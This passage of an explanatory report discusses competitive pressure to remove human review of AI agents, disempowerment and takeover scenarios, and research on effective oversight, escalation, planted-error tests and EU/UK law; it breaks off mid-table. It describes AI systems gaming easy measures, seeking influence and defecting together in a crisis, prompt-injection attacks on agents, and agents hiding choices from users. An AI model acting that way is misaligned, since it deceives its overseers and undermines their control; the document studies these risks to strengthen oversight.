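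Suppose two online shops use AI agents to set prices and buy stock, and each employs people to review the agents' larger decisions. Each shop makes $10 million a year. A shop that drops review saves $1 million in wages and, because it reacts faster, takes $2 million in profit from its rival. Its agents also make more mistakes, which cost it $2 million in refunds and cost its rival another $2 million because customers lose confidence in both shops.

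If one shop drops human review, it makes $11 million and its rival makes $6 million. If both drop it, each makes $7 million.

| | Shop B keeps review | Shop B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Shop A keeps review | A: $10m, B: $10m | A: $6m, B: $11m |
| Shop A drops review | A: $11m, B: $6m | A: $7m, B: $7m |

Shop A earns $1 million more if it drops review, whether or not B does, and B is in the same position. So both drop it, and both end up $3 million poorer than if they had both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither manager is reckless or wrong about the risks.

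Let $c$ be the wages a shop saves, $g$ the profit it takes from its rival, $h$ what its extra mistakes cost it, and $e$ what they cost the rival. The dilemma arises when

$$h < c + g \quad\text{and}\quad c < h + e$$

The first condition makes dropping review profitable for either shop, and the second means that both earn less once both have dropped it. The dilemma can arise even if each shop bears the full cost of its own mistakes. With $e$ at zero, each shop would make $9 million after both dropped review, still less than it started with, because the extra speed only moves profit from one shop to the other. Trading firms that pay to save a few milliseconds are in a similar race.

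If review prevents so few mistakes that $h + e$ is less than $c$, both shops gain by dropping it, and there is no dilemma. Some of the review that companies drop under pressure may be like this, since typical reviewers added little to the automated check in Anthropic's experiment. But this calculation leaves out the harm that mistakes do to customers, who have no say in whether the shops keep review.

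### Changing the payoffs

A shop in this example gains $1 million by dropping review, so it has no financial reason to do so if that adds at least $1 million in other costs. Liability can add those costs. If a shop without review has a one-in-five chance each year of losing a lawsuit over its agents' mistakes, an award of more than $5 million makes the expected loss larger than the gain. Liability is a weaker deterrent if the shop would go bankrupt before paying, or if nobody can trace the damage to an agent.

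Customers can also make dropping human review unprofitable. If most of them prefer a shop with human review, the faster shop might take only $500,000 from its rival and lose $500,000 overall by dropping review. This deters a shop only if customers can tell which shop really reviews its agents' decisions. A shop could advertise human review but give its reviewers only two seconds per decision, which is too little time for a real check.

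A rule requiring review at both shops, with a fine above $1 million for breaking it, would leave each with $10 million instead of $7 million. Both therefore have a reason to support the rule, even though each would break it if it could avoid punishment. The rule helps less if a third shop can sell to the same customers from a country that hasn't adopted it.

The shops might keep their reviewers even without a rule, because they compete every year. If a manager removes hers and expects her rival to do the same next year and never go back, she can expect to gain $1 million once and then lose $3 million a year. She does better to keep her reviewers if she values next year's profit at more than a quarter of this year's. But this requires each manager to see what the other is doing, which is harder with 20 competitors than with one.

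### What companies have done

Coding agents provide some early evidence of how much companies gain by asking people for approval less often. Anthropic reports that, among business customers that adopted Claude Code's automated check in place of approval prompts, users of the check submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). This figure doesn't appear to come from an experiment, so the most productive programmers may simply have switched first. Pull requests can also be trivial or wrong. Even so, a manager who believes the figure will find it hard to justify keeping the prompts.

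Many users had removed prompts themselves. By June 2026, besides those who had switched permission checks off, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules allowed any Python program to run, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted the automated check because tiredness with prompts was leading its engineers to bypass permissions entirely.

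These users may have skipped the prompts because they were annoying, rather than to keep up with a rival. A programmer who does this on her own project bears most of the damage if something goes wrong, so her choice isn't a prisoner's dilemma, though it is closer to one if she works with customers' records. The motive matters for choosing a remedy, because a rule that relieves companies of competitive pressure won't make prompts less tedious.

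A company may also lose human review without deciding to drop it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on a literature review and 14 interviews with experts in security, AI and investigations. It reports that operators review a useful agent's work less critically, lose track of what it has done and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. Interviews can't show how common this is.

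Other companies have moved people to a later stage of the process. At Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, research agents work overnight and staff review the finished code in the morning. Claude Code brings the user back if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. AI companies compete on safety as well as speed. Anthropic advertises a test it commissioned in which hidden malicious instructions never succeeded against its newest models with the check on, but succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against an OpenAI model with a similar feature. Publishing the comparison suggests that Anthropic expects customers to care about safety.

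The best-known report of a company putting people back into decisions is disputed. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that after a series of outages in Amazon's shop, junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026) and said that only one of the incidents involved AI and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, Amazon said, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If the original report is right, a few expensive outages were enough to outweigh the gain in speed. Senior engineers would then face the workload problem, since they would have to read what everyone else's agents produced.

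### From one market to a whole society

Some AI safety researchers think that the pressure on the two shops could, across a whole economy, end human control of society. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) begins with goals that are easy to measure. A police force can use AI to reduce crime, but it is easier to train the AI to reduce *reported* crime. The AI may then learn that discouraging complaints works better than preventing burglaries. Companies face the same problem with profit, and politicians with approval.

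For a while, people notice flawed measures and choose better ones. As the systems become more complicated, people also need AI to find the flaws, and they need yet another measure to judge that AI. A country could slow down, but Christiano expects it to fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really are getting richer.

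In Christiano's second, more violent scenario, training may produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems would behave well as long as doing so earned them more responsibility. During a war or a natural disaster, many of them might stop cooperating at the same time. Automated forces might also ignore an order from military leaders. These are descriptions of failure rather than forecasts. In the discussion below the essay, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

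Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, puts competition at the centre. His main story, the production web, goes roughly as follows:

1. Companies buy software that advises managers, then let it do the managing. Companies that hold back lose ground.
2. The most automated companies trade with one another faster than human-run companies can. With robotic factories, they come to need nothing from outside the group.
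3. They replace their workers and stop using human-run banks, which are too slow. Regulators lose the paper trail.
4. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely placate them. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove harm in court.
5. People depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. Production gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water.

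Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate and regulators that demand detailed reports. In the last version, some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries follow or decline in importance. Every version ends the same way. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, so changing the whole group's plan may be easier than stopping one member. By the same reasoning, fixing or closing one company won't stop the production web, and governments would have to reduce the competitive pressure.

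The early steps are easy to believe. A board that questions its automated chief executive every week might switch to once a quarter after a rival does, and would then take longer to notice problems. Competition alone does not explain the last step, because companies that served their owners faithfully would have no reason to use up the owners' drinking water. Critch therefore supposes that the software's real objectives, which training shaped to produce good business results, have drifted from what anyone wanted.

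*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers, who earn about 60% of US national income by the paper's figures, and customers, whose spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reasons to educate people and keep them reasonably content. Even a dictator needs police officers to follow orders, which they sometimes refuse to do.

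If AI does this work, those reasons weaken. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose to those that don't, and countries that rely on people for defence or administration to lose to those that rely on AI. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might still hold elections, but it would risk little by ignoring the results. The paper's closest real example is oil states, whose governments can fund themselves without taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the needs that helped create them.

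### Whether owners and voters keep control

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a person could let AI systems invest her money without consulting her, stay competitive, and still own the profits. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital, and if they do, governments can tax those wages. Davidson also thinks handing decisions to AI could be good for people, provided the AI reliably pursues their interests, because people are often selfish or incompetent.

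Ownership gives control only if the owner can find out what the AI systems are doing. In Christiano's first scenario, investors still own their shares and try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that they have succeeded. Most people also own little capital, and Kulveit and colleagues add that taxing AI to support them would make them dependent on a state that is coming to need them less. Davidson accepts that power might end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials, and disputes only the claim that those few would lose it too.

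*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for organising AI agents as a new kind of corporation, responds to the worry that AI will disempower people by noting that they will still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people could keep all those rights while real power moves to automated processes. In its account, officials come to see public deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions and then lose the ability to challenge them.

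*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment, in which people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Delegation alone isn't disempowerment, because people may still be able to replace a system or change the arrangement. A tax office could test how much it depends on its agents by turning them off for a week each year. If its staff can't process a single return, Parliament would find it harder to reform the office than its legal right to do so suggests.

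People may also resist before that happens. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including the feedback that speeds it up but omitting the feedback that would slow it down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The workers threatened by AI are often skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than the weavers did. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better able to absorb job losses because of its labour protections.

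Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but think that AI surveillance and automated police could stop it early. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Differences between countries help only if the cautious ones can stay cautious under competitive pressure, and Christiano and Critch doubt that they can.

Much of this disagreement depends on the size of $g$, the advantage of going without people. Customers, courts and governments can easily outweigh a gain of 1% a year from dropping human review, but probably not a doubling of output. Davidson objects that Kulveit and colleagues never work out how strong the pressure is, and he thinks the few leading companies and states could coordinate against it because they face the same choice repeatedly. But coordination that relies on punishing cheats later fails if a cheat can win outright before then.

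### Armed forces

War comes closest to that situation. An army that loses to a faster one may not get a second chance, and no court or customer can make up for its loss.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, warns of a "flash war". Two countries' autonomous weapons might react to each other as trading algorithms did in the Flash Crash, and turn a small incident into a battle before any commander understood what was happening. Exchanges could pause trading and cancel some trades afterwards, but no one has the authority to pause both sides of a war, and a missile strike can't be undone.

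Some military decisions have to be made too quickly for people. If a ship first detects a missile flying at twice the speed of sound when it is 25 kilometres away, the crew has less than 40 seconds to respond. Navies therefore have defensive weapons that can fire automatically while a person supervises, but supervision doesn't always work. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crews of highly automated US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

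In other cases commanders choose the pace. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, that Israeli intelligence officers had used an AI system to select suspected militants in Gaza as targets. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. According to Abraham's sources, officers mainly checked that the target was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Checking a target's sex would catch few of these errors. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said the system only helped analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that they had to examine each target independently.

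Abraham's sources described pressure from above to produce more targets. If the account is accurate, no incoming missile forced the officers to decide in 20 seconds. They could have taken an hour over each target, but they would have approved far fewer. With reviews this short, an army can keep a person in the loop and still get most of the speed it would gain by removing them.

US policy doesn't require a person to approve each target. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate. They can exercise it when deciding where and when to use a weapon, which may then select targets itself. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts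 some supervised weapons that defend against attacks that leave little time to respond. The signed limits on a shopping agent are similar, though conditions change more on a battlefield than in a shop.

A country that holds its weapons to a stricter standard will want its rivals to do the same. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise was comparatively easy to make because a false alarm could destroy the country that automated its response. Each side has a strong reason to keep people in that decision whatever the other does, so the payoffs differ from those of the two shops.

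Conventional weapons are harder to cover by agreement, because it would be difficult to check that people remained in control of them. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update may be enough to remove the approval step. Each side might then suspect the other of cheating and prepare to do the same. An officer who spent only 20 seconds on each target would also satisfy a promise to involve people in every decision.

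## Roles and interfaces that keep human judgment effective

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. An officer who has 20 seconds for each target can refuse to approve a strike, but has little chance of finding out whether they should.

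### What an overseer needs

A stop button that doesn't work or an objection form that nobody reads gives a person no power. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". Access to the facts means knowing enough to recognise a danger and pick an action that would avert it, even if that knowledge is imperfect. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out. A person may lack it if they are exhausted or if their job is so dull that anybody's mind would wander.

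An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must also check the hiring software for bias may not want to find any if correcting it means interviewing candidates she considers weaker. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers can't stop someone with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but they can make the job satisfying enough that more people want to do it well.

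Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. People seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026), which reports an experiment involving a drone crash, found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those with one.

One change to a job can affect several of these conditions. Time pressure limits what a reviewer can learn and may leave her no time to intervene. Having to explain her decisions can make her more careful, but if she must file a report only when she overrules the system, she may stop overruling it.

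### Five roles for a user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five roles and illustrates each with the same agent and the same request for a research report.

| Role | Who does the work | What she must see | What she must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | She does, with help when she asks | Suggestions, before the agent acts on them | Call on the agent and ignore its advice |
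| Collaborator | They divide it between them | The shared plan and the agent's progress | Edit the plan or the work, and take over |
| Consultant | The agent, which asks for her views | The plan and findings, while her answer still matters | Comment, pause the agent and ask for changes |
| Approver | The agent, which stops only when blocked or before consequential actions | The proposed action and its likely effects | Choose what needs approval, then allow or refuse it |
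| Observer | The agent | A log, and warnings of trouble | Shut the agent off |

An operator stays in practice because she still does the work, so the role suits high-stakes expert tasks. An approver saves effort when there are many small decisions, but she is prone to approval fatigue, which a badly behaved agent could exploit. An observer can only shut the agent off, so she needs a monitor good enough to show when she should. The same person can take different roles for different tasks. A shopper might want to be a consultant when her agent buys a dress and an observer when it buys washing powder.

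Developers could measure how much help an agent needs to finish a task by first testing it alone. If it falls short of a target, they could repeat the test with a user who approves its actions, then with one who also gives advice, and keep increasing the user's role until the agent meets the target. These tests would not measure whether the user would notice the agent doing harm.

### Showing people what the agent did

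Most agents show users a record of their steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check such records in Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent operates a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. According to the record, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

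In a second study, 12 people used three kinds of summary to judge whether an agent's answers were right.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| A short account with citations | 52% | 83% |
| A list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Each figure for wrong answers comes from only about 23 judgments, and the tasks weren't balanced across the designs. But the participants' explanations fit the ranking. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart drew attention to the process.

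Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then combined the list with the full record and tested it on 12 more people. Those who spotted a wrong answer did so in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but overall accuracy hardly changed. People who missed an error were also more confident that the answer was right, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6, which suggests that a checklist can make a poor check feel thorough.

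Confidence was just as misleading in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect that passed the supplied tests. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

Participants made some extra check in 65 of the 71 cases, but only 35 of these cases produced evidence of the defect, and in five of the 35 they didn't recognise it. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, but charging a customer and refunding the same amount would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces should highlight the requirements that no test has covered, though they haven't tried this.

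### Approving plans and standing limits

Approving one plan takes less attention than approving 50 actions, and users reject many more plans than single actions. Magentic-UI lets users edit the plan before the agent starts, take over the browser at any point, and approve irreversible actions separately.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested plan editing with 248 people, who supervised a simulated assistant through six tasks such as booking flights. Some could edit the assistant's plans and others had to accept them. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5. Editing raised the rating of one flawed plan from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4, but it lowered the average ratings of three perfect plans to between 4.3 and 4.8. On one of these three tasks, setting an alarm, the assistant's success rate fell from 92% to 78%.

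Editing also took more mental effort, and it didn't help people tell good plans from bad. Their trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time, whether or not they could edit it. Today's agents are much better than that assistant, so they write more plans that an edit can only make worse. Users may do better to answer specific questions about a plan than to rewrite it.

A good plan can still go wrong when the agent carries it out. Standing limits help because code can enforce them at every step. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such limits to save people's attention for decisions that need it. Limits fail when they are too loose, like the Claude Code rules that let any Python program run, or when the danger lies in something nobody thought to limit.

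### Escalating the cases that need judgment

Many actions fall between those that a limit can safely allow and those that it should forbid. A system should escalate one of these to a person if

$$p \times h \times d > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the action is harmful, $h$ is the harm it would do, $d$ is the chance that she would stop it if it were harmful, and $c$ is the cost of the review, including delay and any harmless actions she refuses. This is the earlier comparison between asking and acting, adjusted for a reviewer who misses things.

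Suppose a review costs $10 and the reviewer catches 39% of harmful actions. The system should escalate an action when the probability of a mistake times its cost, $p \times h$, exceeds about $26. If a mistake would cost $50, the system should escalate when the probability is above about 51%. The threshold falls to 2.6% for a $1,000 mistake and 0.026% for a $100,000 mistake. If too many actions qualify, the system should send the reviewer those where a minute of her time prevents the most harm.

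Escalation is useless if the reviewer can't recognise the problem, because $d$ is then close to zero. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 75% of the hidden defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task. To catch errors like those in the second task, a company needs a better test or a more expert reviewer.

Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, one way to decide when a system is too uncertain to act. The system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. An agent told to email Sam would send the message if only one Sam fitted, and ask if two did. The 95% is an average over many cases, and it holds only if new cases resemble those used to set up the system. The method also doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would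 do, so designers still need the rule above.

An agent that has misunderstood an instruction may still be confident, so something other than the agent has to look for doubtful cases. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitors can find important choices that an agent never showed its user, such as assumptions it made when the instructions were incomplete.

Several different monitors may catch more errors than a single monitor. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI reviewers on them. The best reviewer caught 71, and together they caught 93. Litvak had created all seven of the missed errors by deleting something from a paper. An agent's failure to tell a customer about a fee could be just as hard to catch. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and a pool of monitors that raised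 many of them would soon overwhelm the human reviewer.

Sending people fewer cases doesn't guarantee that they will judge them better, and in Yan's experiment they didn't.

### Staging, delay and undo

An agent can prepare an action without completing it, such as by saving an email as a draft or changing a copy of a database, so that a person can correct the result before it takes effect. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested a form of this with PISTA, an agent that splits spreadsheet work into steps a user can inspect and change. Sixteen people used both PISTA and an ordinary agent. With PISTA, they caught errors that a check of the finished spreadsheet wouldn't have revealed, and they felt the result was partly their own.

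But a user who inspects 50 steps is nearly back to approving 50 actions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all its changes at once. The user can then see how the changes fit together, although an early mistake may have spread through the whole batch. A sensible place to end a batch is just before the agent does something hard to reverse.

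A delay before an agent acts helps only if someone reviews the action in that time. Undo functions also need testing, because a company that has never tried to restore its backups may discover during an emergency that it can't.

### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

People who have seen a machine's answer tend to notice the evidence that supports it. One remedy is to make them think first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

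When the AI was wrong, people who were immediately shown its suggestion followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People using the three designs that encouraged thought followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People without AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so the three designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

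Forced reflection barely changed overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without it. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that people did slightly worse with reflection when the AI was right, scoring roughly 67% rather than 72%. Reflection is therefore most useful where wrongly trusting the AI does much more harm than wrongly doubting it.

The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. On a stricter measure that also required choosing the best replacement, their score on the AI's wrong suggestions rose from 2% to 11%. Other people's scores rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

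Nobody in this experiment supervised an agent, and a user can't work out every step of a long task before she sees the agent's version. But if the agent is choosing a supplier, for example, she could write down the price she expects and the one requirement she won't give up before she looks at its choice.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

Airports can check whether screeners are paying attention through threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of real bags. Screeners then learn how they did, which gives them practice with threats they hardly ever see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage search in which people missed four times as many targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many planted images to retrain and pass a test before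 they return to work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of 600 images judged that 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in trays and 8% for images of bags. A screener who learns to recognize the fakes could therefore score well and still miss real threats.

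Planting errors may be more useful for measuring attention than for improving it. In simulated breast screening, this worked no better than having two people examine each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also caused more false alarms.

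Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, planted wrong suggestions in a code-completion tool, such as one that decreased a counter instead of increasing it. Among 55 students, those who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with a single key press also accepted far more of the wrong ones (correlation 0.73). This is partly true by definition, because someone who accepts every suggestion also accepts the planted errors. Students who rejected the planted errors did only slightly better on the programming task.

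The effect of a reminder may also fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the result needs repeating.

A company could plant false actions among those its agents propose, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and block them from running even if someone approves them. It would need many of them to estimate how often a reviewer catches them, since a reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere between 56% and 94%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to misses with a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a score can stop measuring good oversight once people work to improve it.

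### Rotation and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between assisted and unassisted work. Experts should regularly do the underlying task themselves. An accountant who reviews an agent's invoices could process a batch by hand one afternoon every two weeks, which would take about 5% of her working time. If the agent processed the same batch separately, comparing the results would test both her and the agent.

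Alternating may not preserve skill, since the colonoscopy studies in Poland and Japan had opposing results. Rotation also causes delays, because a reviewer who has just arrived knows little about what the agent has been doing and needs time to catch up.

None of this helps much if a reviewer's employer rewards her for approving quickly. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want companies to drop output targets that discourage scrutiny, and to choose reviewers who don't benefit when the agent's work is approved. Someone using her own agent can't separate these roles, because she wants the task done and is also supposed to stop the agent if something goes wrong.

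### What researchers have tested on agents

Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups. Many of the remedies come from other fields.

| Group | Examples | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Deciding first, prompts to reflect, approval of consequential actions | Agents for approval prompts, with poor results; AI-assisted decisions and AI search for the rest |
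| Decision design | Limits, batch review, automated checks, better displays | Agents for automated checks and displays; little direct evidence for batch review |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times and refusals, planted errors, audits | Mainly medical alerts, AI-assisted decisions and airport security |
| Training and exercises | Practice without AI, learning to notice fatigue | Mainly research on automation and skill |
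| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shifts | Mainly research on fatigue and automation |
| Role design | Choosing qualified reviewers, separating roles, changing incentives | Mainly work psychology and argument |

Experiments on agents have used planted errors to measure oversight, but they don't show that planting errors would improve oversight. Two of the monitoring ideas are new and untested. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. The other is to track whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires.

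### Redesigning a flow of 600 actions an hour

Suppose a company's 20 agents propose 600 actions an hour, or 4,800 in an eight-hour day. Of those 4,800, forty contain small mistakes that cost $5 each, and ten would do serious harm, at an average of $1,000 each. Without review, the damage comes to $10,200 a day. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each action can look at 30% of them. If she catches as small a share of the harmful actions she sees as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, she will stop about 4% of all the harmful actions.

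The company could redesign the flow as follows:

1. Code sorts the actions by type, without relying on the agent's own description. Reading files, writing drafts, making changes that staff can undo and placing small orders within a daily cap all go ahead at once. These make up 4,320 of the actions.
2. An automated check examines the other 480, such as payments to new suppliers and messages to customers. It refuses ten, clears 422 and escalates 48.
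3. A person reviews those 48, or six an hour, for six minutes each. She sees the original instruction, the proposed action, the agent's assumptions and anything it looked for but couldn't find.

She is busy for 36 minutes an hour, and the earlier queue formula gives an average wait of 15 minutes for an answer. The next table assumes that she catches 39% of harmful actions, the same share that people caught of the hidden coding defects. The other numbers are invented.

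| Route | Actions a day | Harmful actions | Damage that still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead within limits | 4,320 | 40 small | $200 |
| Refused by the check | 10 | 6 serious | $0 |
| Cleared by the check | 422 | 1 serious | $1,000 |
| Reviewed by a person | 48 | 3 serious | About $1,800 |
| Total | 4,800 | 50 | About $3,000 |

The redesign prevents about 70% of the damage. The reviewer herself prevents about $1,200 of it a day in 4.8 hours of reviewing, or roughly $250 an hour, before counting any harmless actions she refuses. If better displays and training raised her catch rate to 80%, the remaining damage would fall to $1,800.

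The way actions are split between her and the check also fits the escalation rule. The actions she reviews have an expected harm of about $62 each, well above the $26 threshold, while those the check clears have an expected harm of about $2.40 each.

She could spend her spare time reviewing some of the 422 cleared actions, but only one of them is harmful. If she picked eight a day at random, she would find a harmful one about once every 53 working days. The company would learn more about the check by running 100 planted actions through it, provided they resembled real ones.

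An average can hide rare but disastrous errors. If one serious error in 1,000 cost $1 million, the average harm would roughly double. At ten serious errors a day, the agents would attempt such an action about once every 100 working days. The company could require two people to approve any payment above $10,000 or any deletion of the only copy of something, whatever the result of the automated check.

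## Laws and rules that keep people involved

A company that voluntarily redesigns its reviews may abandon them once a competitor does, but a law can hold every competitor to the same standard. Lawmakers and companies have tried or proposed at least five kinds of rule, which would do different things for a woman whose bank lets an AI agent decide who gets a loan.

| Rule | What it gives her | What can still go wrong |
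|---|---|---|
| A right to human review | A person reconsiders her refusal if she asks | She may not know that she can ask |
| A duty to design for oversight | Bank staff can understand, override and stop the agent | They may not look closely enough to do so |
| Liability for the deployer, the company using the agent | The bank pays if the agent wrongs her | She has to prove it, and the money may come too late |
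| Staged permission | The agent decides alone only after people have checked its early decisions | The early decisions may not include any rare mistakes |
| Enforced delay | A decision takes effect only after a waiting period | Nobody may look at it in that time |

The bank might try to satisfy some of these rules by having an employee sign whatever the agent decides. Whether this works depends largely on whether the law treats that signature as a human decision.

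### Rights to human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

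Under guidance from European data protection authorities, companies cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token reviewer. A reviewer counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had dismissed drivers for suspected fraud, and found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part.

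The EU's Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor assessment of her. SCHUFA wouldn't tell her how it had weighted her data, and argued that it only supplied scores while lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost everyone with a low score. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, she could have asked the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

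The judgment doesn't set a threshold for relying too strongly on a score. A lender that follows 98% of low scores may have careless staff or a very good score. A court could learn more by asking whether staff see anything besides the score, how long they spend on each case, and what happens to an employee who disagrees with the score.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

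The Act also made automated decisions easier to use. The tightest restrictions now cover decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other significant decisions, a company has to tell the person about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask.

### A duty to design for oversight

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, developers must build high-risk systems, such as software for judging people's creditworthiness, so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk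 systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has delayed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

| Law | Applies from | If an employee merely signs |
|---|---|---|
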